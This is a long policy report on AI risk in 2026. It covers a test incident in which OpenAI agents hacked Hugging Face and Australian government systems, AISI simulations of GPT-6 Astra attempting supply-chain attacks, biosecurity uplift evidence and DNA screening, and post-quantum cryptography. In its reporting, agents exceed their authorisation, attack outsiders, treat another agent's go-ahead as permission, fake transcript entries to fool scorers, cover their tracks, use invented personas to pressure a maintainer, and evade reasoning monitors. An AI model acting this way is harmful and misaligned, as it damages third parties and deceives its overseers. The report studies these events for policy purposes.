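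The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Sol agents copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI reported that the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data.

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In another test after the incident, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software made a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure, which means OpenAI's customers were getting a better-protected system than the one its researchers were testing.

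### Whether the agents knew they were out of bounds

In many cases, the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unauthorised. One agent noted that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if it had received permission. A few agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical, but METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at that stage quickly joined in.

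The agents were trying to pass a test, and METR found no sign of a larger aim. OpenAI attributes their behavior to training that had sometimes rewarded elaborate cheating, models that rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and teamwork training for some agents that had led others to cooperate where they shouldn't. If that is right, some of the fixes are fairly simple, such as removing broken tasks and rewarding a model for stopping when it gets stuck. Making a model reliably ignore bad instructions from other agents is harder, and OpenAI is still building the training for that.

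METR's investigation is the best outside evidence, but OpenAI set its scope and could redact the results. The three investigators spent six days at the company and could not run the main model. There was too much material to read, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts also contained faked entries, because some agents had found a way to run one command while the record showed another. METR saw only small trials of this trick, all apparently meant for the scorer and not for human readers.

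### Similar incidents elsewhere

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, Britain's AISI found that agents in one of its own tests had been attacking real people. AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, according to its *Incident Report*. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people's systems rely on. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project, then invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

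AISI had given these agents open internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. It had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking. OpenAI pointed out that the prompt listed which networks were in and out of scope but included no explanation of how agents could use the internet. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible, although agents misbehaved in some runs without that fault.

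Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reported that some commentators wondered whether the disclosure was a publicity stunt. That seems unlikely, because GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service and helped to clear up after them, and because the disclosure embarrassed AISI. On 21 July AISI had published a finding that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, and four days later its agents started attacking third parties. Even AISI, which measures how fast new models improve, was using precautions suited to older ones. It admitted that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

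Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI. Anthropic had reported agents that broke out of sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies (The Decoder). AISI also cites a Reuters report that a Meta model hacked another company during a test.

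News emerged in September that governments had been among the victims. In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had broken into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but had not reached individual medical records. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reported that Australian officials learned of the breaches almost three months after they happened. On 29 September OpenAI apologised for the delay, and three days later it disclosed a hack of another Australian agency (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026).

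The security firm Asymmetric Security found that the agents in Australia had tried to erase traces of their activity, but could not tell whether the concealment was deliberate (The Straits Times, *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*, 2026). OpenAI also said its agents had interacted with several American government websites in unexpected ways (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites*, 2026). It is unclear from that statement whether the agents broke in. The research group Transluce found signs that agents might have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange as late as September (Nolan, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, 2026). If Transluce is right, some of this activity continued after OpenAI had tightened its controls.

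### Which rules applied

The agents used the same hacking ability that had worried governments since April, so existing defences were some help. Hugging Face contained the attack much as it would have a human one. But most of the new rules concerned who could use a model and when a company could sell it, and in this case the developer was using its own model and no sale was involved.

The American review of new models is the clearest example. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, after weeks of government vetting and a day after the agents rebuilt their message board. The vetted model was behind about 5% of the attackers. Trump's June order gave OpenAI no reason to submit a research model it would never release. Biden's rescinded order would have required a report on such a model if it crossed the computing threshold.

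Nobody had been hurt, so California's SB 53 required an incident report only if the faked transcripts counted as a model deceiving its developer. OpenAI could have argued that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program rather than OpenAI itself. The EU's AI Office could not use its enforcement powers until two weeks after OpenAI started shutting down the tests, and even then it was disputed whether the AI Act applied. Britain had no relevant law, and AISI disclosed its own incident voluntarily.

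Older law may have more force. Fortune (2026) judged that the company that created agents like these could well be liable for them. Criminal law is harder to apply, because hacking offences usually require a person who intended the break-in. To sue for compensation, a victim has to know who caused the damage, and Australia did not know for almost three months.

### AISI's simulations of GPT-6 Astra

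Before OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether it would behave the same way. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, describes the tests. The task was a hacking evaluation, as in July, but this time other language models simulated the whole environment, including the internet, so Astra could attack a simulated open-source project rather than a real one. AISI again switched off the filters that would normally block such actions.

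Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI gave it fewer tests. In a typical run, Astra wrote malicious code for an outside project and created fake identities to submit it. Sometimes it sent harmless contributions first to build trust, or argued against reviewers who had spotted the problem.

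Clearer instructions greatly reduced the attacks. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke one, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 when AISI told Astra plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives earlier AISI figures that show a similar drop, from 60 cases in 499 runs to 2 in 500 when AISI barred use of the internet. Astra also often asked for permission first. The simulation always replied automatically that it should use its best judgement, which Astra sometimes treated as permission.

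The comparison with Sol doesn't separate willingness to attack from skill. A more capable model finishes more of the attacks it starts, so the rate of completed attacks could rise even if the model tried no more often. AISI says the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and acted differently. It might have been less careful because nobody could get hurt. OpenAI's own tests found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. Both results could be true, since a model can become better behaved in general and worse in one kind of situation. The 29.2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often Astra would attack a real project, but it shows that OpenAI had not removed the behaviour from the successor system.

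### Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months

Anthropic's chief executive thought the incident could have been far worse with a better model. Writing in September, Amodei (2026) accepted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt in July and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worried that 6 to 12 months later, between March and September 2027, a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no probability or calculation for this.

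The estimate depends on three assumptions, one of which is that models will keep improving at an accelerating rate. Amodei attributes this acceleration mainly to AI's growing role in building its successors. GPT-6.2 Astra's later success on AISI's Zero Energy range supports the assumption for hacking ability.

He also assumes that the future swarm will be about as ready as July's to act against its developer's intentions. AISI's simulations and OpenAI's tests give conflicting evidence on whether this tendency is growing or shrinking. And he assumes that the swarm would run without adequate safeguards. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and testing in which models at Sol's level or above use tools, and expects staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was false. Other developers, and people who download open-weight models,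 may be less careful.

Amodei gives too little support for the word "persistent". July's agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and their attack on Hugging Face faded after a large batch of test runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR does not know. To keep running after its developer tried to stop it, a swarm would need a copy of the model and powerful chips, which most hijacked home computers and office servers don't have. The agents did gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster a week later, so a more capable swarm could plausibly steal computing power. But July's incident is much better evidence that agents will attack outsiders than that they could keep going once someone tried to switch them off. Amodei also leads a company that competes with OpenAI, although he acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic and asked every developer to act as if the Hugging Face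 attack had been its own.

### The political response

The first substantial response came from the companies. OpenAI locked away the research model, paused some of its training and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Amodei called for slower development and for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies.

Governments moved more slowly. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the Medicare breach "obviously unacceptable", and Knox (2026) described growing pressure for an international response in *Newly uncovered OpenAI attacks put more pressure on global leaders to act*. Britain's October measures included work on how to report near misses. The July evidence supports this work, because OpenAI's staff had seen a near miss in late May, six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A duty to report it might have led someone to ask what the agents were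 doing. The same duty would apply equally to a successor with abilities nobody has predicted.

A legal power to order a shutdown would have done less. OpenAI could stop its tests at any time, and began doing so the day it noticed the problem. Before then, it didn't know it needed to stop them, and a regulator would have known even less. The power would help if a developer refused to stop, but by itself it can't stop a system that has gained access to computers its developer doesn't control.

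July's incident hinted at a danger that a hotline between the United States and China could help with. Agents from an American company broke into the systems of an allied government, which learned the cause months later. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials might well have taken it for an American attack. A quick call could prevent that misunderstanding, but only if the American government knew what had happened, and in July even OpenAI took more than a week to work that out.

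All of this depends on noticing what agents are doing, and the main tool for that may become less reliable. OpenAI's monitors depend largely on models writing down their reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade those monitors, though most of the tests instructed them to try. The agents in July did not try to evade monitoring, and planned their attack in plain English.

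## Biological weapons: a risk whose defences take years to build

Hugging Face stopped the July attack by cutting off the intruders' access, and software companies responded to Mythos by patching their code. Neither remedy works on an epidemic, which is why Leicht and Phillips-Robins call Mythos, in some ways, "easy to deal with". Defenders such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks may have needed only the few weeks' head start they got. A government that waits for a frightening model before ordering vaccines and protective equipment may have none to hand out when someone misuses the model.

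Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect that model to arise much as Mythos did, as a side effect of useful work, because the leading companies now want their models to do biological research. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes developers applying the techniques they refined on code to the life sciences.

Even where patching has been slow, as in open-source software, a patch costs almost nothing to copy once written, whereas a vaccine has to be tested in trials, manufactured and given to people.

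### How long each defence takes

Leicht and Phillips-Robins give no figures for these lead times. The table sets some against the gap between two recent frontier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) carries the date 3 September, and the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. (Anthropic took 63 days to get from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.)

The vaccine figure is the time from the publication of the Covid-19 virus's genetic sequence to the first Western authorisation of a vaccine. The drug figure is Amodei's, for the time a candidate usually takes to get through American or European regulators. In DNA synthesis screening, companies that sell made-to-order DNA check their orders and customers so that nobody can simply buy the genes of a dangerous pathogen. The screening dates come from *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by the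 non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, and from 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026).

| Defence | Lead time | In 75-day model intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Patching software, with early access to the model | A few weeks | Less than 1 |
| A new vaccine at emergency speed | About 11 months | 4 to 5 |
| The American DNA screening policy, from publication to full force | 340 days | 4 to 5 |
| The same policy, from the presidential order that required it | 29 months | About 12 |
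| A new drug at normal speed | 7 to 8 years | 34 to 39 |

It is harder to say how long protective equipment and pathogen surveillance take to build, because a country can have some of each quite soon but needs years of spending to have enough. Equipment has to be stockpiled before demand surges; in the spring of 2020, hospitals in rich countries ran short of masks within weeks. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), treats Covid-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in America's biological monitoring, and calls for systems that stay ready all the time.

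Counting model releases exaggerates the problem, because a new model is not necessarily more dangerous in biology than the last. It is better to measure how much warning a government would get. Suppose a developer finds a dangerous biological ability in its newest model and its safeguards hold. The danger becomes much harder to contain once an open-weight model has the same ability. In hacking, open-weight models catch up in four to six months, according to Britain's AISI. If biology follows the same pattern, a screening policy published on the day of the discovery and phased in at the American pace would take full effect five to seven months after an open-weight model caught up.

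Vaccines are even harder to prepare in advance, because nobody can start developing one for a new pathogen before identifying it. But governments can pay ahead of time for factories, trial networks and research on likely families of viruses.

AI may shorten some of these times. Amodei expects simulations to replace some of the slow experiments in drug development, and wants regulators to decide now what simulation evidence they would accept. He thinks faster approvals might help biodefence too. Faster approvals would narrow the gap between attack and defence, but only if regulators prepare before an emergency, so governments would still have to act early.

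### How much AI helps

AI developers warned about biological risks before they warned about hacking. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, partly because its own trials had found that the model helped people plan how to acquire biological weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat the product as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, one step below its top rating. OpenAI first gave a model a High rating for hacking in February 2026.

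Hacking then overtook biology in OpenAI's ratings. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has the company's top rating for hacking but is still only High for biology and chemistry, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. Governments can fairly be criticised for having a warning about biology nine months before Mythos and doing little about it. Sceptics can reply that the biological rating has not changed in sixteen months of newer models, but each rating covers a broad range, so a model can improve a lot without its rating changing.

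SecureBio, an outside non-profit that tests models for biological risk, found much the same when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models and no clear step up.

None of this shows whether a model would help a real person do harm. Researchers try to measure that with uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who don't. The largest laboratory study of this kind is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a well-equipped lab to work through tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the best models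 of the day, with the safety filters off, and 76 to a group that had only the ordinary internet.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the core sequence. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and Hong and colleagues estimated from the pooled tasks that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. Only nine of the 153 people finished, so the trial had little chance of detecting anything but a very large effect on the final outcome.

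*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a review of the transcripts and notebooks by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, traced the result partly to bad advice, which the models had often given. Many people had read the result as proof that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that a chatbot can't supply. On one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having got the planning right, and 12 of them (21%) then succeeded at the bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%. The paper also reports that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

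This weakens the reassurance the trial seemed to offer. It doesn't show that a 2026 model would have changed the result, because some participants with flawed plans might have failed in the lab even with better ones. Repeating the trial with current models would be more informative than any reanalysis.

The effect is much bigger for work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of them with up to 13 hours to work. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems where a comparison was possible, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Despite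 the safeguards, 89.6% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

The studies that found no effect are mostly smaller or older. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2024, a red-team exercise with 15 teams and an Anthropic trial with 30 experts, neither of which found a significant difference. An Anthropic laboratory trial in 2025 also found no evidence of uplift, but it had only eight participants. By contrast, in Anthropic's trial of Opus 4, which contributed to the stricter safeguards, participants scored 2.53 times as high with the model as without it.

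The models have kept improving at computer work since then. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading models matched or exceeded human experts on tasks that combine biology with software. They are weaker at carrying out a whole project. Britain's AISI found that models gave better answers to biology questions but still struggled to complete a design task from beginning to end, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Turner, who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, examines the gap between such tests and actual danger in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). The gap is considerable, because test scores don't measure how many people want to cause an epidemic or how many of them would get caught.

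The trials may also have tested the wrong people. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which users had asked Claude for help with research that could have supported biological weapons, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, pointed out that the users were scientists. Someone with a laboratory and years of practice does not need a model to teach them bench skills, but they might need its help with work outside their specialty. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, finds that models help more with digital analysis than with physical work, and suggests that experts may use AI to fill gaps in their expertise. If they do, a null result among undergraduates is only modestly reassuring.

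The evidence therefore supports concern about biology without supporting the claim that a biological Mythos has already arrived.

### What governments have done

American screening of DNA orders predates today's AI chatbots. Scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and companies developed voluntary screening software in the mid-2000s. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes everything since as a series of reactive steps by government and industry.

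In April 2024 the Biden White House made screening a condition of federal research money. In an order on the safety of biological research signed on 5 May 2025, President Trump told agencies to revise or replace those rules. The health department's page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, carried a notice that it would be updated when the new version was available. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline. In the meantime, researchers, technologists and former White House officials had called for compulsory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

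The new policy is considerably tougher than the old one. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), the old rules largely let suppliers vouch for themselves, but NIST will now verify the screening tools. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and become ineligible for up to five years.

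The policy's biggest weakness is that it applies only to people who take federal money. NTI notes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy also leaves out the benchtop machines already in laboratories, according to Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 quotes. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but found some of its key terms vague. The government has also given NIST a lot of work at short notice without matching funding.

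Congress could extend screening to every buyer. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules. The House also has a bipartisan bill, and large American DNA companies support legislation that covers the whole market. Both bills were still pending in November, and NTI hoped for a law early in the next Congress. Commerce would then have another year to write the rules.

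Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, examines parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and thinks American rules may spread abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers. Even optimists expect progress to take several years. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, from the funder Sentinel Bio, aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

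Governments have done less about testing models for biological risk. The trigger in Trump's June order on AI depends only on a model's hacking ability. A July White House policy on high-risk biological research calls for monitoring AI dangers (Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026)), but it is aimed at laboratories and their funders. Europe's code of practice requires its signatories to assess biological risk. In the United States, such assessments depend on companies inviting testers in.

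That voluntary testing can be useful. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw probably never reached customers, but the model's own refusals now provided a second layer of protection.

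The United States has become less prepared in one respect. In August 2025 the health department announced it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The first Covid vaccines that Western regulators authorised used mRNA, which was a large part of the reason they took only 11 months. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes the country's biosecurity system as "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threat.

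Washington responded to hacking much faster. Its AI order and review framework together took under four months, while the DNA policy took 18 months from order to publication. But the DNA policy is the stronger rule for anyone with a federal grant because, unlike the cyber framework, it is public and has penalties.

### Ordinary neglect

Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness whether the next pandemic is natural or man-made. Her position suggests an objection to the critics' explanation of why biological defences are neglected. If these defences are worth having regardless of AI, governments may be neglecting them for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Governments were underfunding public health long before frontier models existed, and voters rarely reward spending on preparing for a disaster that doesn't happen.

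A little algebra helps to separate the two arguments. Let *n* be the yearly chance of a natural pandemic, *a* the extra chance that AI-assisted misuse adds, *B* the loss that a defence would prevent if a pandemic came, and *C* the yearly cost of the defence. The defence is worth buying if

(*n* + *a*) × *B* > *C*

If *n* × *B* already exceeds *C*, the defences are worth buying whatever the value of *a*. A high value of *a* is then a reason to buy more of them, and sooner. On this view, the mixed results of the uplift studies do not justify delay, and a government that neglects vaccines is making an old mistake about pandemics rather than underweighting the next AI systems.

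The objection is reasonable for vaccines, surveillance and masks. The cuts to vaccine research are hard to explain as a failure to foresee better AI, since the case for that research never depended on AI. Cyber defence has received similar treatment, as the proposed cut to CISA's budget showed, so governments can apparently underfund protection against present dangers too.

It works less well for DNA screening, which does nothing about a virus that jumps from an animal to a person. Screening is worth paying for only because someone might misuse synthetic DNA, deliberately or carelessly, which AI plausibly makes more likely. The United States made the most progress in 2026 on screening, which is where neglect should be most obvious if governments ignored dangers from future models. However, the policy grew out of an order about laboratory safety, and it is hard to tell how much worry about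 AI contributed.

The public health budget also cannot explain why biological testing of models is not compulsory. Such testing needs specialists and access to the models, which cost very little compared with a vaccine programme, and it would be unnecessary if AI did not exist. SecureBio first got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its public release and delivered its final report four days before the release. No American law required OpenAI to wait for that report.

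## Encryption: a threat governments planned for years ahead

Replacing the world's encryption takes longer than developing a vaccine, and the United States started early. In December 2016 NIST invited cryptographers to submit algorithms that a quantum computer could not break, and it published the first replacements in 2024. As of October 2026, nobody had still built a quantum computer that threatened existing encryption. By December 2026, AI models had found weaknesses in some of the old encryption.

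### What a quantum computer would break

Public-key cryptography lets a browser and a bank agree on a secret key even though strangers may be listening. Each side publishes one number and keeps a related number private, and an ordinary computer would take impossibly long to work out the private number from the public one. The same mathematics produces digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or a software update. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) explains that cryptography protects bank logins, phone calls, Wi-Fi, cars and power grids.

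RSA, one of the two common public-key systems, depends on the difficulty of factoring. Its public number *N* is the product of two large primes, and anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor discovered how a quantum computer could find them quickly:

1. Pick a number *a* that shares no factor with *N*, and list the remainders that *a*, *a*², *a*³ and so on leave on division by *N*. The list eventually repeats.
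2. Find *r*, the length of the repeating pattern. For a large *N* this is hopeless on an ordinary computer but feasible on a large quantum one.
3. If *r* is even, calculate *a*^(*r*/2) − 1 and *a*^(*r*/2) + 1. These usually share factors with *N*.

With *N* = 15 and *a* = 7, the remainders run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so *r* is 4. That gives 7² − 1 = 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 7² + 1 = 50, which shares the factor 5.

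A similar method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common public-key system. It does not break AES, the cipher that encrypts most data once the two sides have agreed on a key, so NIST mainly had to replace the public-key systems.

### The replacement programme

NIST ran an open contest in which cryptographers spent years trying to break one another's entries. Some succeeded late in the process. In 2022, two researchers at KU Leuven used a single processor core to break the smallest version of SIKE, a fourth-round candidate, in about an hour.

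The three standards of August 2024 are ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA (ABI Research's *U.S. NIST Publishes Draft Guidance*). ML-KEM is for establishing shared keys, and the other two are for digital signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on hard problems about lattices, which are grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA relies on hash functions, so a breakthrough in solving lattice problems would not break it.

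The government then had to get people to use the new algorithms. A national security memorandum of May 2022 had already set 2035 as the target for federal systems (Mabey, *NIST's Urgent Call*, 2024). On 22 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), which brought the date forward for the most important civilian systems. They must use the new algorithms for key establishment by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031.

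NIST's own timetable, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), followed on 27 October. NIST will deprecate the old algorithms after 2030, meaning that anyone still using them accepts a risk, and disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). The deprecation applies to RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026).

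NIST estimates that adopting the new algorithms throughout deployed technology could take 10 to 20 years. Counting from the release of the standards in 2024, adoption would meet the 2035 deadline only if it took 11 years or less. EconoTimes also reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that none of the 24 agencies it examined had fully carried out three basic preparations. Some lacked a list of the systems that used cryptography, or staff who understood it.

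### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, gave a simple test for when to start. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years migration will take, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. It is already too late to start if

*x* + *y* > *z*

The reason is that an attacker can record encrypted data now and decrypt it later. The NSA warned in a release on 2 December 2026 that adversaries are already doing this (quoted at length in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Data that an organisation sends on the last day of its migration, *y* years from now, has to stay secret for another *x* years. An attacker who can break the encryption before then can read the data while it still matters.

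Suppose a health department must keep patient records secret for 7 years. It starts its migration at the end of 2026 and finishes 4 years later, at the deadline in Trump's order. The table compares a quantum computer that arrives in 12 years with an attack that arrives in 5.

| Case | *x* | *y* | *z* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack at the end of 2038 | 7 | 4 | 12 | 1 year to spare |
| Attack at the end of 2031 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 years too late |
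| Attack at the end of 2031, faster migration | 7 | 2 | 5 | 4 years too late |

In the second case, the department finishes its migration a year before the attack arrives and still loses six years of records, because everything it sent from 2025 to 2030 needs protection beyond the end of 2031. Migration cannot protect the records from 2025 and 2026, because an attacker may already have copies. But finishing two years sooner would protect the records from 2029 and 2030, so a department that fails Mosca's test still has good reason to hurry.

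Signatures are less urgent to replace, because someone who learns to forge a bank's signature in 2031 can't go back and impersonate the bank in 2028. That means *x* is usually close to zero for signatures, which probably explains why Trump's order allows an extra year for them.

### The findings of December 2026

The first public warning that AI might shorten *z* came in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described how researchers had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and to improve an attack on a cut-down version of AES. Neither result affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis" (quoted in Willison 2026), because the world was already halfway through changing its algorithms. His argument held only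 if AI didn't undermine all the hard problems at once.

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". In their joint statement, published by the NSA, the agencies judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of national security systems to speed up their migration to quantum-resistant encryption immediately. It also told them to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of which websites commonly use (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). These systems already faced a deadline of 1 January, as Otto (2026) noted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Also on 2 December, Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint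 statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI said on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had promptly told the US government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but the companies said that NIST's new standards rest on different mathematics and do not share them. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both had expected to finish migrating their own systems several years from now, but have moved the date to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier.

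That is at least three and a half years before the deadline for the government's most important civilian systems. NIST has until the end of 2027 to complete a pilot migration on some of its own computers.

Britain's NCSC confirmed part of this. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels, so its confirmation was an informed second opinion, not an independent discovery. Whitehouse would not say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The NCSC called for urgent action on migration while pointing organisations to the timelines it had already published.

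The announcements were easy to confuse with papers Anthropic had published on 30 November about lattices, the basis of two of the new standards. Those papers describe a theoretical quantum attack, and the NCSC at first advised organisations to keep to their existing timelines (Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). Whitehouse said the undisclosed finding was "not in the same ballpark".

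Outsiders had to guess which algorithms the secret findings affected. Soghoian (2026) collected the main guesses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves using ordinary computers. Schneier had heard from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken". The Financial Times reported that RSA-2048, a common version of RSA, was not.

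Cryptographers can call an encryption method "broken" while attacks on it are still impractical, so this is less alarming than it sounds. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps, and they would call the curve broken if someone found a way to do it in 2^100. Even then, a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years. If the attack is of that kind, the danger is how much further the next model can improve it. Experts consulted for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly.

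Nobody outside the briefings can check any of this. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's commentary on the July findings, pointed out that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone who has the code can run it and see whether it recovers keys. The companies have good reason not to share code that attacks algorithms in use. But withholding even the names of the algorithms makes it hard for a bank or a hospital to decide what to replace first.

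### The reported pause

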